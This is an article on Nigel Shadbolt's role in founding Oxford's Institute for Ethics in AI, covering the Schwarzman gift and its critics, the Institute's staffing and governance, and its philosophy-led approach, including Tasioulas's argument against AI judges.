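# Nigel Shadbolt and the founding of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI

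## The Schwarzman gift and how Shadbolt came to lead the proposal

The Institute for Ethics in AI is a research institute in the Faculty of Philosophy at the University of Oxford. It studies the moral questions that artificial intelligence raises, such as whether armies should ever use autonomous weapons and how automation affects the value of work. Oxford announced the Institute in June 2019 and launched it in February 2021. It was one part of a £150 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, the American co-founder and chief executive of the private equity firm Blackstone. Most of the money went to a new humanities building, the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre, where the Institute now has its offices.

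Nigel Shadbolt, who led the proposal for the Institute, is a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the late 1970s. According to the University of Oxford's notice of his appointment, *Sir Nigel Shadbolt*, he was Professor of Artificial Intelligence at Southampton and had advised the British government on data since 2009. In 2012 he and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, founded the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes better use of data. He was knighted in 2013 and came to Oxford in August 2015 as Principal, or head, of Jesus College. He also became a professor of computer science there. His term as Principal ended in July 2026. The college chose the diplomat Lindsay Skoll to succeed him from 1 August, according to the University's *Jesus College, Oxford announces the appointment of a new Principal* (2025).

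### What the gift paid for

Oxford's official statement of June 2019, *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities*, is mostly about a building, the Schwarzman Centre. The Centre was to house Oxford's humanities faculties, from English and history to philosophy and theology, together for the first time, along with a library, a 500-seat concert hall, a 250-seat auditorium and exhibition space. The University called the gift its largest single donation since the Renaissance. It also described the gift as "foundational", meaning that Oxford would raise more money from others for the building and its programmes. The statement describes the Institute as one of the Centre's future occupants.

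Some early press reports presented the Institute as the main purpose of the gift. Kirka (2019), in *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies*, wrote for the Associated Press that the £150 million was for a new institute on the ethics of AI, and mentioned the humanities centre second. The BBC's *Oxford University accepts £150m from US private equity boss* opened in much the same way. Shadbolt corrected the mistake in a talk to Oxford researchers in November 2019, which the University released as a podcast. He said that some people had wrongly imagined the whole sum was for the Institute, which was "a significant but a very minority part of that gift". He was excited about that part because it would pay for people, above all for posts in the Faculty of Philosophy.

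The size of the Institute's small share of the gift is not public. Shadbolt gave no figure in the talk, nor did the University in its announcement, and the University's later statements give only the gift's total. The closest measure is the staffing Shadbolt described, about twenty people at the Institute's core after four years or so, which is modest beside a building for seven faculties and a concert hall.

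In March 2022, as Oxford City Council approved the building plans, the University of Oxford announced a further £25 million from Schwarzman, which brought the total to £175 million. The university's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025) puts his total support at £185 million. The Wall Street Journal had reported "over £190 million" in February 2024, but the recipient's own figure is safer, and the Institute also uses it. The Centre opened to academics in October 2025.

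### Richardson's building, Schwarzman's worry, Shadbolt's proposal

The gift began as a fundraising request. Louise Richardson, then Oxford's Vice-Chancellor (the University's chief executive), wanted a home for the humanities and knew that Schwarzman had given to other universities. "I pitched it to him", she told BBC radio on the day of the announcement, according to Computer Weekly's *Oxford University accepts £150m for artificial intelligence research*. In the Guardian's *Oxford to receive biggest single donation 'since the Renaissance'* (2019), she dates the first approach to eighteen months before the announcement, which matches the December 2017 date in Forbes' *Why Blackstone Cofounder Steve Schwarzman Donated $188 Million To Support The Humanities*. A student journalist at Oxford wrote in 2019 that the negotiations had lasted three years but gave no source, and Richardson and Schwarzman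 both remember a later start.

Schwarzman first responded that the plan was too small. He thought the performance venues were inadequate, and Richardson explained that Oxford had scaled back its plans because it feared it would not raise the money. He told her to come back with the plan the University really wanted.

Schwarzman brought AI into the discussion. In 2015 he had sat next to Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, on a bus in Beijing. Ma told him that AI would change how people in every industry worked and might put huge numbers of them out of a job. Schwarzman then had conversations with the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in October 2018 he announced $350 million for a college of computing there, partly because he feared that the United States was falling behind China. At Oxford he worried instead about disruption, telling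 Kirka that AI could bring high unemployment and "destabilize society if it happens too fast". He also told the BBC that most governments were "utterly unprepared" for it.

According to Forbes, Schwarzman suggested during the talks with Oxford that the University apply its strength in the humanities to the ethics of AI, and Oxford was "initially hesitant" before it embraced the idea. Forbes does not explain the hesitation. Schwarzman's own remarks fit this order of events. In Fox Business' *Blackstone CEO*, he called the building a good idea but said that what Oxford could contribute on AI was "really compelling". Years later, in the Schwarzman Centre's *In conversation with Stephen Schwarzman*, he presented the Institute as more of a joint idea. He said that Richardson had approached him about the building, that he had seen a chance to do more, and that "we discussed" creating the Institute.

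Shadbolt became involved about a year after Richardson's first approach. The Wall Street Journal reports that, around the time of the MIT gift, the Vice-Chancellor emailed him to say that a possible donor knew his book about life alongside intelligent machines and hoped for a meeting. Shadbolt likewise recalled in the University of Oxford podcast of November 2019 that the approach had come "about a year ago". The University asked him to prepare a proposal, and he told his audience that the initiative was "very much driven out of" Schwarzman's own concerns about how people might deploy AI systems. In January 2019 he and a small Steering Group of Oxford academics began to shape it. The announcement came on 19 June, so the first version of the plan took less than six months.

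Shadbolt's role was to turn Schwarzman's anxiety about AI into a plan for an institute that a university could staff and run. He did not find the donor and, judging by these accounts, was not the first to think of tying the gift to AI. He was a plausible person to ask because he knew the technology, headed an Oxford college, and had argued publicly the year before that Britain could lead the world in AI ethics.

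### The objections to the donor

In September 2019, opponents of the gift published an open letter. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported 42 signatories, including academics, students, local councillors and activist groups. Yale had also had a dispute over a Schwarzman gift, and the Yale Daily News soon reported 94 signatories, including 23 faculty members, 29 students and 19 alumni. The signatories argued that Oxford would be building with "the proceeds of the exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people", and that Schwarzman was using famous universities to make Blackstone's conduct look respectable.

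Their case on housing relied largely on criticism from Leilani Farha, the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to adequate housing. She had written to Schwarzman that March that Blackstone's practices as a landlord were having a grave effect on that right for millions of people. Blackstone replied that she had made "significant factual errors". It later told Cherwell that it had created over 64,000 rental units since 2012 (*'Oxford Against Schwarzman' anticipates billionaire's arrival with new call to action*, 2019).

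The signatories' claim about the Amazon relied on The Intercept, an American investigative news site, which had linked deforestation to a highway leading to a river port in Brazil. Hidrovias, a company in which Blackstone had invested, ran the port. Blackstone answered that Hidrovias neither owned nor controlled the road. That addresses the claim about the road, but not the broader concern that the port contributed to deforestation. Jacob (2019), in *Too Close for Comfort*, an article for the student magazine The Isis, quoted a World Bank group evaluation in which the port itself was expected to "accelerate conversion of natural habitats into agricultural areas". Jacob was a party to the dispute as a member of Common Ground, one of the groups that signed the letter, but he did not write the evaluation.

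The political criticism of Schwarzman was weaker. He had chaired a business advisory forum for President Donald Trump, and the Oxford branch of the University and College Union (UCU), which represents academic staff, pointed out that he was advising Trump at the time of the "Muslim travel ban". Thomas Clements, a Blackstone spokesman, told Cherwell it was misleading to imply that Schwarzman had played any role in immigration policy. The newspaper had to amend one of its articles to clarify that Schwarzman had not spoken in favour of the ban.

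Individual critics attacked Schwarzman's motives or Oxford's. Tom White, of the campaign Oxford Against Schwarzman, told Cherwell that Schwarzman's donations were about "burnishing his ego" and gaining political influence. Danny Dorling, an Oxford professor of geography, told the Yale Daily News that by accepting the money, Oxford was teaching students that the "greedy and nasty" could expect the same reward.

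Critics also questioned how Oxford had decided to accept the gift. Jacob reported that a non-disclosure agreement covered the negotiations, that the University would not publish its ethical review, and that it had consulted faculty members only after the announcement. The UCU branch asked for a full account of the review and the names of the committee members, and asked the University to clarify how it meant to govern the Institute for Ethics in AI. White's campaign wanted an elected body to vet future gifts, while Common Ground wanted Oxford to refuse this one.

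In its defence, the University said that its Committee to Review Donations, which includes academics from across the University, had approved Schwarzman after considering ethical, legal, financial and reputational issues. It said that the gift was subject to its policy that gifts must not influence "academic freedom or content", and that it had to keep the negotiations confidential until its Council had approved the donation. A spokesperson told Cherwell that publishing the committee's review could harm relations with the donor and "deter prospective donors".

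Richardson had already given a blunter response on the day of the announcement. When the suggestion arose that a Trump supporter's money might prove controversial, she asked whether anyone really thought Oxford should "turn down the biggest gift in modern times", The Independent reported. She added that the University welcomed donors of differing political views. That is a fair answer to a complaint about Schwarzman's party, but it doesn't address the complaints about Blackstone's tenants or the Amazon, which the open letter raised three months later. The University responded to those by asking critics to trust a review whose findings it would not show them.

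### Permanent posts and independence

Another argument for the gift is that it means the Institute's researchers don't need money from the technology companies whose products they study. The best-known version is in Glancy (2023), *How Do We Stop the Robot Takeover? Oxford Dons Have a Plan*, a Sunday Times profile of the Institute. Glancy wrote that Schwarzman had added another £25 million to his gift, so none of the fellows need compromise themselves by taking "soft" funding from big tech. Soft funding, or soft money, is short-term grant income that a researcher must keep winning to stay employed.

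The sum is correct, but the inference drawn from it is wrong. When the University of Oxford announced the £25 million, it said the money would help pay for an ambitious and environmentally sustainable building, and did not mention posts at the Institute. If Schwarzman's money protects the fellows, it does so through the original gift and the kind of job that gift paid for. John Tasioulas, the Institute's first director, had made the point more carefully a few months earlier, in the Blog of the APA's *Interview with John Tasioulas*. He said that members did not depend on soft money because they held established positions, which left them free to pursue the questions they found gripping and gave them equal standing with Oxford's other philosophers. The Institute had then filled three of its five permanent posts and also had four postdoctoral fellows, whose jobs are temporary at most universities.

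This is a good answer to worries about technology companies, within limits. A philosopher with a permanent Oxford post can criticise Google without worrying about next year's salary. But in November 2019 the University told Cherwell that the Institute, "under the guidance of" Shadbolt, was looking for industry partners as well as academic ones, and the Institute again invited partners from business and technology when it moved into its new building. A partnership need not involve money, and a partner that does give money need not gain influence. Still, secure salaries for the core staff don't guarantee that every project will be free of industry funding.

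It does much less to answer worries about the donor. Most of the 2019 critics objected to where the money came from and to the respectability it bought, and an employment contract changes neither. If Farha was right about Blackstone's tenants, that objection still holds even if Oxford's philosophers can write freely.

Permanent posts help limit Schwarzman's influence, because he cannot dismiss a professor. But if Forbes is right, he proposed the subject that the professors study, which is in tension with the University's assurance that gifts do not affect academic content. The assurance is easier to believe if it covers what researchers conclude and not which field gets the new jobs. Schwarzman is also involved in the AI industry. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Blackstone employed fifty data scientists and that he had told the heads of the companies it owns to make AI a top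 priority. Shadbolt took a generous view in the same article, saying that one might expect the technology magnates to be paying for this sort of work, and "it's a good thing Steve is".

The remaining pressure falls on the University more than on any single philosopher. Oxford had already cited the fear of deterring donors as a reason for secrecy, and Clements told the Yale Daily News in 2019 that how a university receives donors affects their willingness to give. Schwarzman has since given Oxford another £35 million, and Lake (2026) reported in Fortune that he plans to build one of the ten largest philanthropic foundations, focused on AI and education. A university that hopes for a share of that has a reason to keep him happy, whatever its professors' contracts say. None of the critics pointed to research that Schwarzman had distorted, and in 2019 they could not have, because the Institute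 had not yet hired anyone. This made the union's question about governance the most practical objection. Shadbolt partly answered it in his talk that November, when he said that the Institute's advisers would be advisory and would "not set the agenda".

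## How the Steering Group turned the proposal into an institute

Shadbolt gave that assurance on 11 November 2019, in a lecture theatre at Oxford's Weston Library. The Institute then had no director, staff or building. He described his role as trying to "steward this into existence", and in the last part of the talk he explained who had designed the Institute and what they wanted it to look like.

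### The Steering Group and its plan

The Steering Group had eight members. Shadbolt and Michael Wooldridge were computer scientists, and Alison Noble was a biomedical engineer. Chris Timpson, a philosopher of physics, was head of the Faculty of Philosophy. Michael Parker came from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities, where medical ethics is a main subject, and Philip Howard directed the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the internet's effects on society. Daniel Grimley, a musicologist, helped run the Humanities Division. He had also been "deeply involved" in planning the new humanities building, according to Merton College's *Daniel Grimley appointed Head of Humanities Division*. He therefore linked the group to the building, which took most of the gift.

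The automatic transcript of the University of Oxford podcast lists the eighth member as "Aseel Fabbri", a philosopher, who is almost certainly Cécile Fabre. All Souls College's *Professor Cécile Fabre* lists distributive justice and the ethics of foreign policy among her research interests. Noble replaced Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist who had left to become chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence. Even counting Parker, philosophers and ethicists held only three of the eight seats, yet the group chose to put the new institute inside the Faculty of Philosophy.

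Shadbolt said that a management committee would run the Institute, with members from more than one of Oxford's four academic divisions (humanities; social sciences; medicine; and mathematical, physical and life sciences). He expected the arrangements to resemble those at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, but the University had not yet confirmed the details. An advisory board would include people from inside and outside Oxford but would not set the agenda. Shadbolt did not explain who would appoint the management committee or what it could require of a director, so much of the union branch's question about governance remained unanswered.

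He said the University was about to advertise for a director and two associate professors, one in philosophy and one in philosophy and computer science. Eventually there would be five associate professorships. Postdoctoral fellows, doctoral students and visiting fellows would join them, along with academics on secondment from other parts of Oxford. Together they made up his figure of about twenty people.

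At least the first two associate professors would also have a place at a college. Oxford's colleges are self-governing bodies where undergraduates live and receive much of their teaching. A philosopher with a college fellowship teaches these students and works alongside colleagues from other subjects. Shadbolt wanted these posts to connect the Institute to the wider University. He also hoped the Institute would develop teaching material for undergraduate and master's courses, and said his own department, computer science, badly needed courses on ethics.

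None of this had to wait for the new building, which he thought might be four to five years away. The Schwarzman Centre took almost six years to open, and the Institute was working for most of that time.

### From the first seminar to the launch

Shadbolt's talk opened the first of the Ethics in AI seminars, which the philosopher Peter Millican convened and chaired. Seven other speakers gave short presentations on subjects ranging from the legal regulation of AI to its use in the health service. They came from the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, the Oxford Internet Institute and medical research at the University. A major aim, according to OxTalks' *Launch of the Ethics in AI seminar series*, was to familiarise people with the research already under way in Oxford. Millican told the audience that academics studying closely related topics often didn't know each other, even when they worked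 half a mile apart, and he called the drinks afterwards an integral part of the event.

Setting up the Institute was delicate because Oxford already had several centres interested in AI ethics, while the Institute had a famous donor and no researchers. Shadbolt showed a diagram with the Institute in the middle and the existing centres around it, which he called a "heliocentric" model. He quickly added that he did not mean to imply that the other centres revolved around an institute that was still being set up.

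The second seminar was postponed from 2 December 2019 to 27 January 2020, according to the episode notes in Metacast's *Ethics in AI*. Its speakers included Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who talked about AI governance. Carissa Véliz of the Uehiro Centre had spoken at the first seminar. By September 2020, Prunkl and Véliz both had jobs at the Institute for Ethics in AI.

The University announced them that month as part of a first team of "seven philosophers" in *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*, a notice on the website of TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, would arrive from King's College London in October as director. Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown, from MIT, were the first two associate professors. Prunkl and Ted Lechterman were postdoctoral fellows. The other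 two were doctoral students who had not yet started their courses, so the Institute had five qualified researchers.

The appointments followed the plan closely. Véliz became a tutorial fellow at Hertford College and Phillips-Brown at Jesus, where Shadbolt was Principal. The only visible difference was that the University listed both posts in philosophy, although Shadbolt had said that one would combine philosophy with computer science. In the same announcement, the University identified Shadbolt as chair of the Steering Group and said that he "led the original proposal". This is consistent with the Institute for Ethics in AI's profile *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt*, which states that he "was asked to lead the setting up" of the Institute.

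Five months later, on 16 February 2021, the day of the launch, the University announced that the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer of Duke University would be the Institute's Head of Technical AI Engagement and a professor of both computer science and philosophy. Conitzer said he hoped to help the Institute engage directly with technical research. By then the Institute had also appointed a head of education and outreach, which brought the total to nine people, according to the University of Oxford's *AI AND DEMOCRACY EVENT LAUNCHES INSTITUTE FOR ETHICS IN AI* (2021). It planned to recruit next in political philosophy and in AI and society.

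The launch was an online panel discussion on AI and democracy. Louise Richardson introduced it and Tasioulas chaired. The speakers were Shadbolt and two political theorists, Joshua Cohen of Apple University (Apple's internal training school) and Hélène Landemore of Yale. More than 1,300 people watched, according to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI*. The panel reflected how the work was divided by then, with Tasioulas running the Institute and Shadbolt, who still chaired the Steering Group, acting as one of the Institute's public voices.

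### The Advisory Council

The advisory board that Shadbolt had described first met on 28 October 2021, as the Advisory Council. It had eight members, and its chair was Michael Ignatieff, who had led the Central European University until that summer. The members included two from the House of Lords, the political philosopher Onora O'Neill and Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who campaigns for children's rights online. Claire Craig and Charles Godfray held senior posts in Oxford, and Yi Zeng worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

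The remaining two members came from business. Anand Rao led work on AI at the accountancy and consulting firm PwC, and Fernanda Viégas was a principal scientist at Google. Their presence qualifies what Véliz had said when she joined, that the Institute's research would be "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech". The University wanted the Council to bring in views from industry, among other fields, and to keep the Institute close to new developments. The Council's role, according to the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI launches Advisory Council and website*, is to "advise, guide and inform", which gives it no power to make decisions. It meets twice a year, so it would also find it hard to direct research in practice. Advisers can still influence an institute without a vote, and the safeguard in Shadbolt's plan was not meant to prevent that.

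### The plan and the Institute in 2026

By 2026 the Institute had passed the size that Shadbolt predicted. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* lists sixteen academic staff and eight doctoral scholars, besides two visiting fellows, two affiliated students and nine administrators. Sorted roughly by field, the academic staff and scholars look like this:

| Field | Academic staff | Doctoral scholars |
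|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 9 | 3 |
| Law | 3 | 1 |
| Social science | 3 | 0 |
| Computer science | 1 | 3 |
| Population health | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

Two of the five permanent posts were still empty when Tasioulas spoke to the Blog of the APA, about three years after Shadbolt's talk. The team page now lists three associate professors and two full professors, but these are not simply the five posts originally planned. Ignacio Cofone, a professor of law, also belongs to the Faculty of Law, and Ekaterina Hertog, a sociologist, divides her post between the Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute. The page does not show which salaries come from Schwarzman's gift.

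These shared posts partly serve the purpose Shadbolt had intended for secondments, since they give people in other departments a lasting reason to work with the philosophers. The institute has also kept its ties to the colleges. Raphaël Millière, whose work on what AI systems can and cannot think makes his the newest kind of appointment, is associated with Jesus College, and several postdoctoral fellows hold college fellowships.

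It is less clear what became of the management committee. The team page lists a senior management team of three, but no committee of representatives from across the University. A staff page might well leave out such a committee, so its absence there proves little.

The weakest part of the outcome is computer science. Neither Conitzer nor the post of Head of Technical AI Engagement appears on the 2026 page, and Phillips-Brown has also gone. Of the five qualified researchers in the first team, only Véliz remains. Some turnover was inevitable because postdoctoral jobs are temporary, but it has left Shadbolt as the only computer scientist among the sixteen academic staff. *About the Institute* lists computer science as one of the four disciplines in the Institute's mission, and the Institute says that it produces apps and open-source code. It can borrow expertise from the Department of Computer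 Science, where three of its doctoral scholars are based, but it has few engineers of its own for an institute that aims to influence how engineers build AI.

### Shadbolt's later posts and the change of director

Shadbolt stayed on after the Steering Group had done its main job. He is now the Institute's Distinguished Senior Scientist and Head of Human Centred AI, and sits on its three-person senior management team with the director and the director of research, Caroline Green. He also supervises one of its doctoral scholars, Desiree Cho, with the computer scientist Jun Zhao. OxTalks' *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt* lists him as host of the Institute's fifth annual lecture, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave at Jesus College in May 2026.

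Shadbolt's research group in the Department of Computer Science works on human-centred AI, which means designing AI systems around people's interests and control. Philipp Koralus directs the Institute's Human-Centered AI Lab, or HAI Lab. He is a philosopher who wants to bring ideas about reason and agency into technology. The similar names make it easy to credit Shadbolt with Koralus's projects.

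After Tasioulas, the Institute appointed Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher who works on ethics and the philosophy of mind, as interim director for twelve months. Harcourt had spent four years at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body, where he helped to develop a programme on responsible AI. The Institute's announcement, *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*, describes him as committed to closer relations with computer science, government and private enterprise, based on independent research. It gives no reason for the change. The Institute's 2026 team page lists him as "Director" rather than "interim director", which may mean a longer appointment or only a shorter title.

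In November 2025 Shadbolt took on a much broader job as the first Chair of AI@Oxford Research, an initiative covering AI research in all four academic divisions and in the University's gardens, libraries and museums. The divisions pay for it jointly, with support from the John Fell Fund, the University's internal research fund. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford Research*, his duties are to map and coordinate the research, present it to policymakers and outside partners, oversee a new website and help prepare large funding bids. The University soon advertised for a full-time coordinator to work with him. According to the University of Oxford's *AI Research Coordinator* (2025), part of that job was to build a network of AI researchers across Oxford, as Millican's seminars had tried to do on a smaller scale.

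The new post is separate from the Institute and has a different purpose. Jim Naismith, who heads the division that includes computer science, said that Shadbolt would "act as an ambassador for AI at Oxford". An ambassador has to attract partners and money, while an ethics institute sometimes has to tell those same partners that they should not build something. Shadbolt now has a senior position in both roles. The two jobs can support each other, since a person who knows what Oxford's engineers are doing can involve philosophers early, but they could also conflict if the Institute wanted to criticise a partner's products.

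An early example of the work came in June 2026, when a government research council chose Oxford to host BOLD, a laboratory that will look for cheaper and more open ways to build AI. BOLD and a second new laboratory share £60 million over six years. Jakob Foerster, an Oxford engineer, leads BOLD with colleagues in London. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) quotes Shadbolt on connecting the University's expertise but does not credit him with winning the bid. The announcement also lists the Institute for Ethics in AI among the existing strengths that Oxford would build on as host.

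## Why the Institute was built around philosophy

In his November 2019 talk, Shadbolt explained why the Steering Group, most of whose members were not philosophers, had put philosophy in charge.

### Shadbolt's argument

Shadbolt started from the claim that almost every use of AI raises ethical questions, whatever the method behind it. In the 1980s engineers built expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. People already wanted to know what would happen to the specialists, whether anyone could trust the machine's diagnosis, and whether the machine could explain it. Shadbolt thought the basic questions were still the same, even though the methods had changed.

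By 2019, companies, governments and professional bodies had published many codes of AI ethics. Shadbolt, citing a recent count, told his audience that the total was "in the low hundreds". Many of the codes closely resembled one another. He suspected that a lot of them were virtue signalling and that others came from people copying a fashionable idea.

He said in the University of Oxford podcast that Oxford's effort would be different because it would be part of the Faculty of Philosophy's research, "in a tradition where the philosophical questions are primary". He had in mind questions such as whether to use a technology at all, who is responsible for it, who gets access to it, and whether the answers vary between cultures. For example, a philosopher can ask whether the police should use facial recognition at all, which is easy to take for granted when writing a code of conduct for it.

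If hundreds of codes have changed little, the reason might be shallow thinking or a lack of enforcement. Shadbolt did not explain why better thinking should come before enforcement. The Institute was built around philosophy partly because Oxford already had the philosophers. In an interview, *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI* (Pickles, 2020), Tasioulas called Oxford's philosophy department the largest in the English-speaking world. A university with a great law school might reasonably have built a different institute.

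### The Warnock precedent

Shadbolt's main example of what a philosopher could achieve was Mary Warnock, who had taught at Oxford. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. IVF left laboratories with human embryos, and there were no settled rules about what scientists could do with them. In 1982 the government asked Warnock to chair an inquiry, whose members included doctors, scientists and a theologian. Their 1984 report recommended that researchers should need a licence to experiment on human embryos and should stop fourteen days after fertilisation. Some members dissented, but Parliament adopted both rules in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which also created a regulator to issue the licences.

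Shadbolt admired Warnock because she "managed to convene an entire regulatory framework" for a technology that worried people. The inquiry could learn from biology what happens to an embryo by the fourteenth day, but not whether research should stop there. Someone had to choose a limit, defend it to people who thought it too strict or too lax, and make it clear enough to write into law.

The Institute for Ethics in AI still presents this history as its model. It says that philosophers made a major contribution to medical ethics forty years ago and that it hopes to do the same for AI. But Warnock had advantages that the Institute lacks, because a government had asked for her advice and the research took place in a few laboratories that the state could license. Tasioulas complained to Pickles that philosophers had once worked on government reports about censorship, gambling and IVF, but none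 had worked on the recent House of Lords report on AI. The Institute therefore had to persuade the government to listen.

### What philosophers are meant to add

Carissa Véliz, who later joined the Institute, spoke at the same 2019 seminar about what a philosopher can contribute. Much of her answer concerned conceptual analysis, or working out what people mean by the terms they use in arguments and what follows from their views.

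Some disputes continue because people use one word for different things. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the seminar that she, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell had spent three hours shouting at each other about what counts as a good explanation of an algorithm's decision. Wachter wanted an explanation that would let a person contest the decision, Mittelstadt wanted one that would justify trusting it, and Russell wanted one that would help him debug his code. Once they understood this, they devised counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, for example that they would have got a loan if their income had been higher. Wachter said that Google and other companies had since implemented the method.

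Véliz also said that philosophers have a finer vocabulary than "right" and "wrong". They distinguish the permissible from the obligatory, and both from the supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty. They also follow a view to its consequences. Many people like the idea of treating personal data as property, she said, until they look at how data and property differ. She did not list the differences, but one is that a person who sells a house gives up all say over it, which few people would accept for their medical records.

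Her best example concerned the line between facts and values. Doctors once treated death as a purely medical question. Then mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a patient's body warm and heart beating after the brain had been destroyed, and that patient's organs could save other people. Whether such a patient has died depends partly on what we mean by a person, which doctors can't settle with a better scan.

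Véliz conceded that nobody needs a doctorate in ethics to have good moral insight. This kind of work also doesn't have to happen in a philosophy faculty, since Mittelstadt did his part in a social science department. Her account is a strong argument for including philosophers, but a weaker one for putting them in charge.

### Tasioulas's humanistic ethics

Tasioulas (2022), the Institute's first director, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that scientists and economists tend to treat ethics as a problem of optimisation, finding out what people prefer and then satisfying those preferences as fully as possible. His main example is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whose book *Human Compatible* is about keeping control of advanced AI.

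Tasioulas objects that if enough Romans enjoy watching lions eat Christians, the sum of everyone's preferences could favour the spectacle. People's preferences may also reflect prejudice or false information, or may have adapted to oppression, so ethics has to ask what we should want. At the 2019 seminar, Tom Douglas of the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics described his colleagues' proposal for dealing with part of this problem. They would ask the public how a driverless car should choose between victims in a crash, then discard any preference that no plausible and widely held ethical theory supports.

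Tasioulas suspects that the preference view is close to a default among leading figures in AI, though one book is thin evidence for this. He acknowledges that some scientists have long thought otherwise, and cites *The Digital Ape*, by Shadbolt and Roger Hampson, as an example.

Tasioulas's own "humanistic" ethics has three parts. The first is that there are many values, such as friendship, justice and understanding, which cannot be reduced to a single scale. A person choosing a career may find several options that are each no worse than the others, so no formula could pick out a best one. The second is that how we reach a decision can matter as well as the result. The third is participation. If a government put a happiness drug in the water supply, people would be content but would not be doing anything worthwhile. Tasioulas argues on the same grounds that a universal basic income would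 not by itself make up for the loss of work.

The approach draws on older philosophy as well as new arguments. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, a white paper for the Institute, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) argue that AI does not force us to start ethics from scratch, and that Aristotle offers the most compelling framework for AI ethics.

Kate Crawford, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has urged people to "focus less on ethics and more on power". Tasioulas replies that critics of power appeal to equality, justice and democracy, which are ethical values or must be defended in terms of them. He is right, but Crawford's advice is also about where to direct attention. Philosophers could still spend years refining an idea of justice while a few companies decide how everyone else will use AI.

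### Would a better AI judge still wrong people?

The claim that process matters is easiest to test with the example of a court. If a court replaced its judges with an AI system whose verdicts were more accurate and consistent than theirs, it is not obvious that a defendant would still have grounds for complaint.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) argues that the defendant would. He makes this harder to show by setting aside mercy and any power to depart from unjust rules, which critics often say a machine lacks. He considers only a narrow sense of the rule of law, mainly the requirement that officials decide cases by the law the state has announced.

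There are serious arguments for AI judges. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. He also cites a study of American asylum applications assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. A fixed algorithm would give identical applications identical answers. Eugene Volokh, an American legal scholar, argues that "what matters is the result, not the process", and would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges.

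Tasioulas doubts the results would be so good, but his main argument doesn't depend on this. He thinks the rule of law chiefly serves to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. People use the law to decide what to do, and they need officials who will apply that same law. He argues that an AI judge would damage this relationship in three ways.

One problem is how to explain an algorithm's verdict. A company might keep its algorithm secret, or its own engineers might not understand it. Even an explanation that a defendant could follow might be of the wrong kind. Researchers found that one image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, so it could be right for a bad reason. Lex Machina, a commercial system, predicts the outcome of American patent cases from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Such data give the losing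 side no legal reason for having lost. The legal reason must also be what produced the verdict. Volokh asks only that the machine supply reasons in support of its result, but Tasioulas calls a justification added afterwards "fool's gold". More recent AI models can write pages of legal reasoning before they answer, but we would still need to know whether that reasoning determined the answer.

Replacing a human judge with an AI system would also remove answerability, even if engineers found a way for the system to explain its verdicts. A human judge commits to upholding the law and to giving this verdict in this case, and the defendant can hold the judge to that commitment. Tasioulas argues that an AI system cannot make a commitment, because it cannot stand back and decide whether the law deserves its loyalty. He accepts that the people who designed and installed the system are answerable for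 it. But he points out that they answer in a general way to everyone affected, often for verdicts they did not foresee, and that no one has made the particular decision and stood behind it.

The remaining loss is what he calls reciprocity. The judge and the defendant both live under the law and can reason about it. In a trial, the defendant argues, and the judge has to show that the argument was heard.

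Tasioulas does not claim that these losses always outweigh better verdicts. In his 2022 essay he contrasts sentencing with cancer diagnosis, where accuracy may be all that matters and patients may not care whether a person or a machine makes the diagnosis.

Kristina Stern, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, later replied to Tasioulas's argument at the Australian Academy of Law's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025). In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern (2025) agrees with much of his analysis but points out that society accepts juries even though they give no reasons and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. She suggests that the real trouble with an AI judge may be the absence of any human and moral framework. She also notes that where politics influences the courts, a human judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

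Stern's jury example mainly weakens the point about explanation. If a defendant can accept an unexplained verdict from twelve citizens, then explanation is not essential to being judged fairly. The example is less of a problem for the idea of reciprocity, because jurors are fellow citizens who live under the same law, and Tasioulas himself uses juries to illustrate that idea.

Stern also warns of "technology creep", in which courts adopt AI as an aid and it gradually comes to shape the outcome. She reports that in some Chinese courts, a platform called Phoenix drafts judgments that a judge reviews and signs. According to an April 2025 report, it had been used in over 15,000 cases. Defendants in these courts can still hold a human judge responsible, but the reasons they read may have been written by AI.

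Tasioulas makes a good case that even a better AI judge would deprive people of something valuable. Whether it would also wrong them depends on the alternative. A defendant facing prison has a real complaint if a competent human judge was available. But someone stuck in a queue of 100 million cases might have more reason to complain about a court that insisted on human judges than about an AI judge.

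### How far medical ethics is a guide

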